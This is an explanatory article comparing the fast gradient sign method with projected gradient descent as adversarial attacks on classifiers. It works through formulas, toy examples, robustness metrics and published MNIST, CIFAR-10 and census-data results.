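# Projected gradient descent compared with the fast gradient sign method: how much accuracy and F1 fall under a multi-step attack

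## Small input changes, the one-step attack and the measures of damage

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong. FGSM changes the input once, while PGD makes many smaller changes and keeps the total within the same limit. Researchers run both attacks against image recognisers, network intrusion detectors and other classifiers, and report the damage as a fall in accuracy, F1 or a related score. The size of that fall depends on the model, how large a change the attacker may make, which score the researchers chose and how they computed it.

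Adversarial examples predate the deep learning boom. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists demonstrations against linear spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently found an effective way to build such inputs using gradients. Szegedy's group also showed that deep image classifiers were easy to fool, but its method had to solve an optimisation problem for every image. A year later, FGSM reduced this to a single gradient computation.

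### The loss, its gradient and the budget

A classifier takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, returns a probability for each class it knows, and predicts the class with the highest probability. These probabilities depend on the weights θ, a large set of numbers inside the classifier. During training, a loss function J(θ, x, y) scores each output against the correct label *y*. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

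The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in some set changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little against it to reduce the loss. The loss also depends on the input *x*, and backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight gradient, can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to *x*, which has one entry per pixel. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. The FGSM tutorial of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, describes the attack as applying the method used in training to the input instead of the weights.

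Some limit on the change is necessary, since an attacker with none could swap the photograph for a different one. The commonest limit in work on FGSM and PGD is a budget ε on the L∞ norm of the change δ. This norm is the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 0.1. Other studies limit the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by 0.25 gives a change with an L∞ norm of 0.25 and an L2 norm of 7.

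Values of ε also mean little without the pixel scale. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. An ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range, would be very visible in a photograph. It is more reasonable on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits.

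### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a single formula:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down.

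The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, not their sizes, because the L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others. Near *x*, the loss is roughly linear, and a change δ raises it by about the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel *i*. Since changing one pixel doesn't limit the others, each term can be maximized separately by setting δᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ. The sum is then ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the budget could raise it more.

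A logistic regression classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels and converts it into a probability. In a three-pixel example with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.5, 0.2, 0.6), the sum is 1.1, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.75, for a loss of 0.29. The input gradient is about (−0.5, 0.25, −0.125). FGSM with ε = 0.4 moves each pixel by 0.4 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which produces (0.1, 0.6, 0.2). The sum drops to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the model picks the wrong class, and the loss rises to 0.85.

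Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget, because the loss always rises as the weighted sum moves in one direction. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

The three-pixel example required a large ε, but real images can be attacked with a much smaller change per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a linear model. If the model has *n* weights of average size *m*, the worst change within the budget shifts its output by ε·*m*·*n*, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the output moves by 19.6. Random noise of the same size, with each pixel equally likely to go up or down, would typically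 move it by about 0.7, because most of the contributions cancel. The paper's main argument was that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the success of a one-step linear attack as evidence.

The best-known result came from a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, it misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same kind of network had an error rate of about 1% on unaltered digits. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of its FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) at ε = 0.1. This ε applied to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it was not a tenth of the brightness range.

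For a deep network, the linear approximation holds only close to the starting point, and FGSM computes the gradient only there. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

### White-box and transfer attacks

The FGSM formula contains θ, so computing it requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the target model's own gradients is called a white-box attack. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial system. NIST gives the main reason to study white-box attacks anyway, which is that they test a system against a worst-case adversary. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. In one case NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation.

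An attacker without the target model's weights can still use FGSM or PGD in a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, computing adversarial examples with its gradients, and sending them to the target. Other attacks query the target repeatedly and estimate its gradients from its outputs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) uses the usual score for a transfer attack, the share of adversarial examples made on a source model that a different target model also gets wrong.

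Transferred examples often do less damage than examples computed on the target network itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second, larger maxout network partly on FGSM examples, which is called adversarial training. Examples computed on this second network gave the original network an error rate of 40.9%, compared with 89.4% for examples computed from its own gradients. In the other direction, the transferred examples did slightly more damage. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on FGSM examples from the original network and 17.9% on its own. The gap is small, but knowing the target better should help an attacker, so this result is a reason to ask whether the white-box attack did as much damage as was possible.

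### Counting errors before and after an attack

All the measures are illustrated with an invented test set of 50 cat, 30 dog and 20 fox pictures. An attacker perturbs every picture that the classifier labels correctly and no others. The confusion matrix below counts how many pictures of each true class received each label, before and after the attack.

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox | Total |
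|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 46 → 30 | 3 → 10 | 1 → 10 | 50 |
| Dog | 2 → 4 | 27 → 15 | 1 → 11 | 30 |
| Fox | 1 → 6 | 2 → 5 | 17 → 9 | 20 |
| Total | 49 → 40 | 32 → 30 | 19 → 30 | 100 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. True classes are in the rows here, but some papers, including *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), put them in the columns, so it helps to check the labels before reading a matrix.

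Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of inputs. Before the attack it is (46 + 27 + 17)/100 = 90%. Robust accuracy is the same fraction under attack, (30 + 15 + 9)/100 = 54%. Some papers call it adversarial accuracy, and some report its complement, the misclassification rate, which is 46% here.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying the same way under every change within the budget. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing this figure exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical at scale. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. Some images may survive only because the attack was too weak, so the measured figure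 is an upper bound on the strict one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also warns that a more powerful attack may yet be found. The strict robust accuracy is therefore at most the 54% reported above, and such figures are hard to interpret without the attack and ε used.

Attack success rate (ASR) takes the attacker's side. Most authors compute it only on the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack:

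$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs correct before and wrong after}}{\text{inputs correct before}}$$

In the example, 90 pictures were right at the start and 36 of them flipped, so the ASR is 36/90 = 40%. This is not one minus the robust accuracy, which would be 46%. The difference is the ten pictures that the classifier had wrong from the beginning, for which the attack deserves no credit. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write the relation as

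$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

and here 0.90 × 0.60 is indeed 0.54. The two complements agree only when the model makes no mistakes on clean inputs. The ASR is also the relative fall in accuracy: 36 points lost out of 90.

*RobustBlack* uses ASR for this reason, to compare models that start from different clean accuracies. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) reports the "impact" of an attack as the score after the attack minus the score before it, in percentage points. Its MobileNetV2 classified only 18% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an attack could lower its accuracy by at most 18 points, and a small impact on this model doesn't show that it is robust.

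The convention is common but not universal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of initially correct inputs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by the number of all inputs. With the same 36 flipped pictures, that would change the rate from 40% to 36%, or to 46% if the ten original mistakes also count as successes. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, uses the initially correct inputs but averages the rate over classes. For the same invented pictures, that gives 42%, because the attack flipped a larger share of the foxes than of the cats.

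### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy doesn't show which classes an attack affected. Precision and recall do, because they are calculated for each class from three counts: true positives (TP), members of the class that received its label; false positives (FP), other inputs that received its label; and false negatives (FN), members of the class that received another label.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

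F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower value when the two are far apart. After the attack, the fox class has 9 true positives, 21 false positives and 11 false negatives. Its precision is 9/30 = 30%, its recall is 9/20 = 45% and its F1 is 18/50 = 0.36.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.94 → 0.75 | 0.92 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.67 |
| Dog | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.50 |
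| Fox | 0.89 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.45 | 0.87 → 0.36 |

A class's recall is the accuracy on that class's members. Precision also depends on how many members of other classes receive its label. If the attacker had left every fox picture alone, the fox class's precision would still have halved, from 17/19 to 17/38, because the model labelled 21 cats and dogs as foxes. Two attacks can therefore produce the same robust accuracy and quite different F1 scores. A class's F1 does not depend on how its errors are split between false positives and false negatives, as long as their sum stays the same.

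Under a strong attack, a model may never predict a particular class. The precision for that class is then 0/0, which is undefined, but its F1 is 0 if the test set contains any members of the class. F1 is undefined only when the class has no true positives, false positives or false negatives, in which case scikit-learn's *f1_score* function returns 0 by default and issues a warning.

To get one number for the whole classifier, researchers average the classes' F1 scores. Macro F1 gives each class equal weight, while weighted F1 weights each class by its number of true members. The attack on the 100 pictures lowers macro F1 from 0.89 to (0.67 + 0.50 + 0.36)/3 = 0.51, and weighted F1 from 0.90 to 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.56. Macro F1 is lower after the attack because the small fox class did worst, an effect that becomes much larger when a class is rare.

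When each input has exactly one label, micro F1, which pools the counts of all classes before applying the formula, equals accuracy, and so does recall averaged with the same weights as weighted F1. Opitz also shows that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an additional error, which is a drawback in a measure of damage.

"Macro F1" can mean either the average of the per-class F1 scores or the harmonic mean of precision and recall after each has been averaged over the classes. On the attacked pictures the two versions differ little, at 0.509 and 0.517. But Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that they can differ by as much as 0.5, more than the whole effect of many attacks. Authors often don't say which version they used. Opitz went through 42 overview papers for classification competitions in language processing, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their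 metric.

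## How projected gradient descent works and why more steps usually help

Recomputing the gradient at each step helps because its signs can change as the image changes, so adjusting a pixel's value in a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower the loss by the end.

### The algorithm

PGD grew out of the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Their method starts at the clean image, applies the FGSM formula repeatedly with a small step, and after every step clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that this is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, applied to the negative of the loss. Going down the negative loss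 means going up the loss, which is why an attack that climbs has "descent" in its name. Mądry and colleagues also began each run at a random point. The full procedure is:

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel and add it to the original image *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, using the correct label *y*.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
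4. Project the result: move any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any pixel outside the valid range, such as 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until *T* steps are complete.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the available computing time allows, and keep the most damaging result for each image.

With Π for the projection and *r* for the random numbers, a single run is

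$$x^{0} = \Pi(x + r), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Projection is easy under an L∞ budget because each pixel has its own allowed interval. If ε = 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.95 must stay between 0.85 and 1. Under an L2 budget, the attack instead shrinks the whole change δ until its length is ε.

Like FGSM, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps, which always have the same size, because they make the step size easier to set. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, so a step proportional to the gradient could be tiny when the attack has the furthest to go.

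The random start is optional. Users can switch it off in *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for PyTorch, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* describes the simplest form of PGD as starting from the clean image. Two papers that report "PGD" may therefore have run somewhat different attacks. With no random start, a single step and α = ε, PGD is the same as FGSM.

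FGSM needs one gradient computation per image, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD needs one for every step of every restart. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps and three restarts, and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly after all three. That comes to 60 gradient computations per image, or 600,000 for the 10,000 test images, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. Evaluations of defended models can need many more, since the usual recommendation is at least 1,000 steps, according to *Stop Walking in Circles*. The same paper found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries runs every step even if the model misclassifies the image after the first few.

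Kurakin and colleagues limited the computation their attack needed. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16. They compared the two attacks on the Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, but its effect then stayed about the same until ε = 32. The basic iterative method did more damage when ε was below 48. Above that, its effect levelled off, while accuracy under FGSM kept falling to almost 0 at ε = 128. By then the FGSM images were so degraded that people couldn't recognise them either.

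### A two-variable example

Suppose that an input has only two features, *u* and *v*, and that a model classifies it correctly as long as the following margin is positive:

$$m = 1.2 - u - 0.2v + 0.8uv$$

The loss rises as the margin falls. The clean input is (0, 0), where *m* = 1.2, and ε = 1, so the attacker may move each feature anywhere between −1 and 1. The margin changes with each feature at the rates

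$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial u} = -1 + 0.8v \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial v} = -0.2 + 0.8u$$

At (0, 0) these rates are −1 and −0.2. Raising either feature lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by the full budget and arrives at (1, 1). If the rates stayed constant, the margin there would be 1.2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0. It is actually 0.8, because the term 0.8*uv* grows from 0 to 0.8. The model still classifies the input correctly, and a shorter step in the same direction wouldn't have caused an error either, because the lowest margin on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 0.75.

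PGD with α = 0.5, also starting from the clean input, takes a different path.

| Step | Point (*u*, *v*) | Margin | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | *u* up, *v* up |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | *u* up, *v* down |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | *u* up, *v* down |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | −0.1 | *u* up, *v* down |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.4 | none possible within the budget |

The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM. At (0.5, 0.5), however, the rate for *v* is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, which has the opposite sign because raising *v* lowers the margin only while *u* is below 0.25. PGD therefore starts to lower *v*, and the third step produces a misclassification. That step would take *u* to 1.5, but the projection returns it to 1.

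The final point is also the worst case within the budget. With one feature fixed, the margin is a linear function of the other, so its minimum over the square is at a corner. The margins at the corners are 0.8 at (1, 1), −0.4 at (1, −1), 1.2 at (−1, 1) and 3.2 at (−1, −1).

Mądry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the loss along straight lines from CIFAR-10 images to their FGSM and PGD versions. The loss sometimes rose faster at first in the FGSM direction, but at the edge of the budget it was always higher for PGD.

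### Linear models, where extra steps add nothing

PGD did better than FGSM in the example because a gradient sign changed along the way. In a linear model with two classes, the signs can't change, so the reasoning behind FGSM's signed step holds across the whole budget and PGD can't do better.

Let the model compute *w*·*x* + *b*, and let *y* be +1 or −1 according to the correct class, so that the model is right while the margin *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) is positive. As in the two-variable example, the loss rises as the margin falls. A change δ within the budget alters the margin by *y* times the sum of *w*ᵢδᵢ, which has a lower limit:

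$$y\sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\ge\; -\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

FGSM reaches this limit because it sets δᵢ = −ε*y* sign(*w*ᵢ). PGD is constrained by the same ε, so it can at best equal FGSM.

Clipping to a valid range doesn't change the conclusion, because each feature then has its own interval of allowed values, and FGSM with clipping moves the feature to the more damaging end of that interval.

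The restriction to two classes matters because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a single change usually can't line up with the weight vectors of several classes at once. With three or more classes, the gradient is a mixture of those vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, so its signs can change as the probabilities shift. PGD can then beat FGSM even on a linear model. An attacker could still find the exact worst case by applying the two-class solution to the correct class and each other class in turn.

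Rivas and Frank (2026) directly check the two-class result in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network (one hidden layer of 64 units) to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacks could change only six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, with ε measured in standard deviations of each feature. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over three training runs. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner.

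| ε | Logistic regression, FGSM | Logistic regression, PGD | Neural network, FGSM | Neural network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9040 | 0.9040 | 0.9111 | 0.9111 |
| 0.1 | 0.8643 | 0.8643 | 0.8645 | 0.8645 |
| 0.2 | 0.8156 | 0.8156 | 0.8046 | 0.8044 |
| 0.3 | 0.7580 | 0.7580 | 0.7321 | 0.7314 |

For logistic regression, the two attacks gave identical results at every ε. Balanced accuracy, the average recall of the two classes, fell from 76.45% on clean data to 64.12% at ε = 0.3 under both attacks. PGD started from a random point, but its ten steps of 0.2ε could move a feature from one end of its allowed range to the other, so every run could finish at the same corner as FGSM.

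PGD also gained almost nothing over FGSM on the neural network, even though the network isn't linear. At ε = 0.3, the network's balanced accuracy was 62.77% under FGSM and 62.75% under PGD, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. The gradient's signs probably seldom flipped within the budget because there were six features to change and the network had only one hidden layer. PGD is therefore not guaranteed to lower the score more than FGSM.

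### How far deep networks depart from linearity

Many deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its outputs are linear functions of the pixels within each region of the input space, with slopes that change at the borders between regions. If a clean image and its FGSM version lay in the same region, the argument for linear models would apply to a two-class network, and PGD would have no advantage over FGSM.

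Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every border a straight line crosses. They applied it to the line between an image and an FGSM version that the network misclassified. The line passed through many regions, generally more than a line of the same kind in a random direction. In one comparison, for a normally trained network, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the images ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. The gradients along the rest of the line differed from the gradient at the clean image, the only one FGSM uses, by more than 250% on average.

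Sotoudeh and Thakur took this finding as evidence against the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. It is more limited evidence about FGSM, because FGSM had succeeded on the images they studied and needs only the signs of the gradient's entries, which can stay the same even when the entries' sizes change a lot. The finding still suggests that the FGSM change is often not the most damaging one available.

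*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that supports the linear view. If an attacker may change only *k* of an image's *n* pixels, chosen at random, the largest possible shift in a linear model's output is proportional to ε times *k*. Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD against ResNet50, a deep network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with different values of *k*. When they plotted the success rates against ε·*k*/*n*, the results for different *k* fell on almost the same curve, as the linear model predicts. The two results can both be right, because a network's average response to attacks of different sizes may follow a linear rule even though the best direction changes on the way to each adversarial example.

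Durgule measured such changes of direction during the attack by recording the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps. This is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the new gradient is perpendicular to the old one. The experiment used small convolutional networks and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pictures of clothing. For a network trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.1, the similarity at the first step averaged 0.76. For one trained with ε = 0.2, it averaged 0.20 and rose at later steps. For a normally trained network, it was moderate at first and then declined.

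An attacker doesn't always need many steps, even when the gradient changes between them. Durgule's normally trained network misclassified most images after the first update and all 10,000 test images by the end of the attack. The network trained with ε = 0.1 misclassified some images early and others only after many steps. *Stop Walking in Circles* reports similar behaviour on ImageNet. On an undefended ResNet50, PGD with α = ε/4 needed a median of three steps to cause a misclassification, so a typical image was misclassified before any pixel had moved by the full ε, but some images took thousands of steps. More steps mainly help with inputs that are still classified correctly after the first few, and models trained to withstand attacks have more of these.

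The benefit of extra steps also depends on the budget, ε. Mądry and colleagues found that at small ε, the loss around an image is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find adversarial examples near those of PGD. A larger ε lets the attack move further from the image, so the gradient is more likely to change along the way.

### The reach condition

A pixel that starts at its original value and moves by at most α per step can't be further than α*T* from that value after *T* steps. If α*T* is less than ε, then PGD is really running with a budget of α*T*, whatever ε its users report. To be able to use the whole budget from the clean input, it must satisfy

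$$\alpha T \ge \varepsilon$$

A random start makes this condition stricter because a pixel may begin at one end of its interval when the most damaging value is at the other end, 2ε away. So α*T* must be at least 2ε to guarantee that PGD can reach every point in the budget from any starting point.

| Attack | ε | α | Steps | α*T*/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
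| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strongest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.25ε | 20 | 5 |
| Rivas and Frank, training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Rivas and Frank, testing | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2ε | 10 | 2 |

Only the attack that Rivas and Frank used for training fails the condition. It started at the clean input and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, although its nominal budget was 0.3. They acknowledge this, and they tested their models with a separate attack that took larger steps.

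Their results also show how much this mistake would have affected the test. On logistic regression, ten clean-start steps of 0.01 would have produced the same changes as FGSM with ε = 0.1, even though the nominal ε was 0.3. The normally trained model would then have scored 73.08% in balanced accuracy instead of 64.12%, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 would have appeared to be the stronger attack by about nine percentage points.

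Meeting the condition may not be enough, because some steps go backwards. If a pixel takes *b* of its *T* steps in the wrong direction, it ends at most α(*T* − 2*b*) from its start. For budgets of 16 and above, Kurakin and colleagues used ε + 4 steps of size 1. A pixel could then take at most two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge, whether the attack took 20 steps or 132. This is a likely reason their iterative attack stopped improving at large budgets.

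Larger steps meet the condition sooner, but they can overshoot the best point. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, running 150 steps from each of ten random starts and keeping the best run. Even the smallest step size allowed a total movement of 2ε, enough to reach any point within the budget. For L∞ budgets, ε/10 worked best on average. *Stop Walking in Circles* used ε/4 because it gave good results, though it wasn't the best choice for every model.

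### Local maxima, cycles and restarts

PGD is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change, even when it takes many steps and can reach any point within the budget. The gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current point, so PGD can end at a local maximum, where every small move within the budget lowers the loss, although the loss is higher somewhere else. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but report that, on their networks, runs from different random starts ended at similar losses.

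A small change to the two-variable example is enough to create such a trap. Let the margin be

$$m = 0.8 - 0.5u - 0.2v + 0.8uv$$

From the clean input, PGD with α = 0.5 visits the same points as before and ends at (1, −1), where the margin is −0.3 and the attack succeeds. From a random start at (−0.2, 0.8), it moves to (−0.7, 1) and then to (−1, 1). The margin there is 0.3, and changing either feature would raise it, so PGD stops there and the model still classifies the input correctly.

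PGD fails differently from a start at (0.5, 0.8). It lowers both features to reach (0, 0.3), where the gradient signs reverse, so it raises both again and alternates between these two points forever. Steps of 0.1 avoid this cycle and reach (1, −1). With α = 0.5, about 55% of random starts succeed, 24% end at the harmless corner and 20% end in a cycle. Three independent restarts would raise the chance of at least one success to 91%.

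Cycles also occur on real networks. *Stop Walking in Circles* attributes them to the fixed step size and reports finding them on the boundary of the budget, where PGD may keep stepping toward a maximum that lies outside. One run on a CIFAR-10 model began alternating between two points after 845 of its 1,000 steps. If PGD has no momentum or other memory of earlier steps, it repeats the same path once it returns to a previous point, so further steps are useless. Stopping at the first repeated point cut the number of gradient computations for one ImageNet model from 29.1 million to 2.7 million and left its measured robust accuracy unchanged.

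*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD gets close to a local maximum of the loss under certain conditions. The proof assumes a sufficiently wide network, a squared-error loss, a small L2 budget, and an attack that uses the gradient itself instead of its signs. With high probability, PGD with a small enough step size η then comes within a distance of order √η of some local maximum, in a number of steps of order 1/η². The theorem doesn't establish how the loss there compares with the highest loss within the budget. A general guarantee of finding the global maximum from a modest number of gradients would be surprising, because computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard.

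Restarts reduce the risk that an attack fails because of a bad starting point, but the benefit can be small. *Stop Walking in Circles* tested seven defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with up to 500 steps per image. Jumping to a new random point whenever PGD entered a cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with a single run. If all the runs fail for the same reason, such as gradients that are misleading everywhere, more restarts won't help.

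PGD may fail on some images that FGSM breaks, because the two attacks can finish at different points. Researchers can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives both, so the combined robust accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under FGSM alone.

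## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments of Madry and colleagues

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD with the same budget on the same networks, some with ordinary training and others trained to withstand PGD. PGD removed almost all the accuracy that FGSM had left on the ordinary networks, but it lowered accuracy only somewhat more than FGSM did on the PGD-trained ones.

### Training as a min-max problem

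Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs *x* with correct labels *y*. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. FGSM and PGD are both approximate ways to solve the attacker's problem. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939 onwards.

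If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half for every change within the budget, so no such change can make the classifier err. PGD alone can't establish this, because the highest loss it finds may be lower than the true maximum.

To train a network this way, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of images and then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that in the ideal case a small adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the maximum loss, even though new weights can make a different perturbation the worst one. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a network with ReLUs doesn't have a smooth loss, and PGD may stop at a local maximum. The evidence for the method is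 therefore experimental, and the loss on adversarial examples did fall steadily during training.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network (ResNet), in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. They set ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about 3% of the range, and α = 2. PGD took seven steps during training and either seven or 20 in the tests. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

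| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The wide standard network withstands FGSM on about a third of images but 20-step PGD on only one in 29, so testing it only with FGSM would overstate its robustness. The attack success rates are about 66% for FGSM and 96% for PGD.

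PGD training reduced the accuracy gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD on the wide network from 29.2 to 10.3 percentage points, but it increased the effect of the later steps. Going from seven to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the PGD-trained network and by only 0.6 points on the standard network, because the standard network had few correctly classified images left. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings for their strongest attack on CIFAR-10 and found none that lowered accuracy significantly further.

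Random-start FGSM makes a small random change to the image before taking its single step. It lowered accuracy more than plain FGSM on the standard networks and less on the PGD-trained ones. On a standard network, the gradient at the clean image is probably a poor guide for the attack, so computing it at a nearby point helps. On a PGD-trained network, that gradient seems to be a better guide, so the random change wastes part of the perturbation budget.

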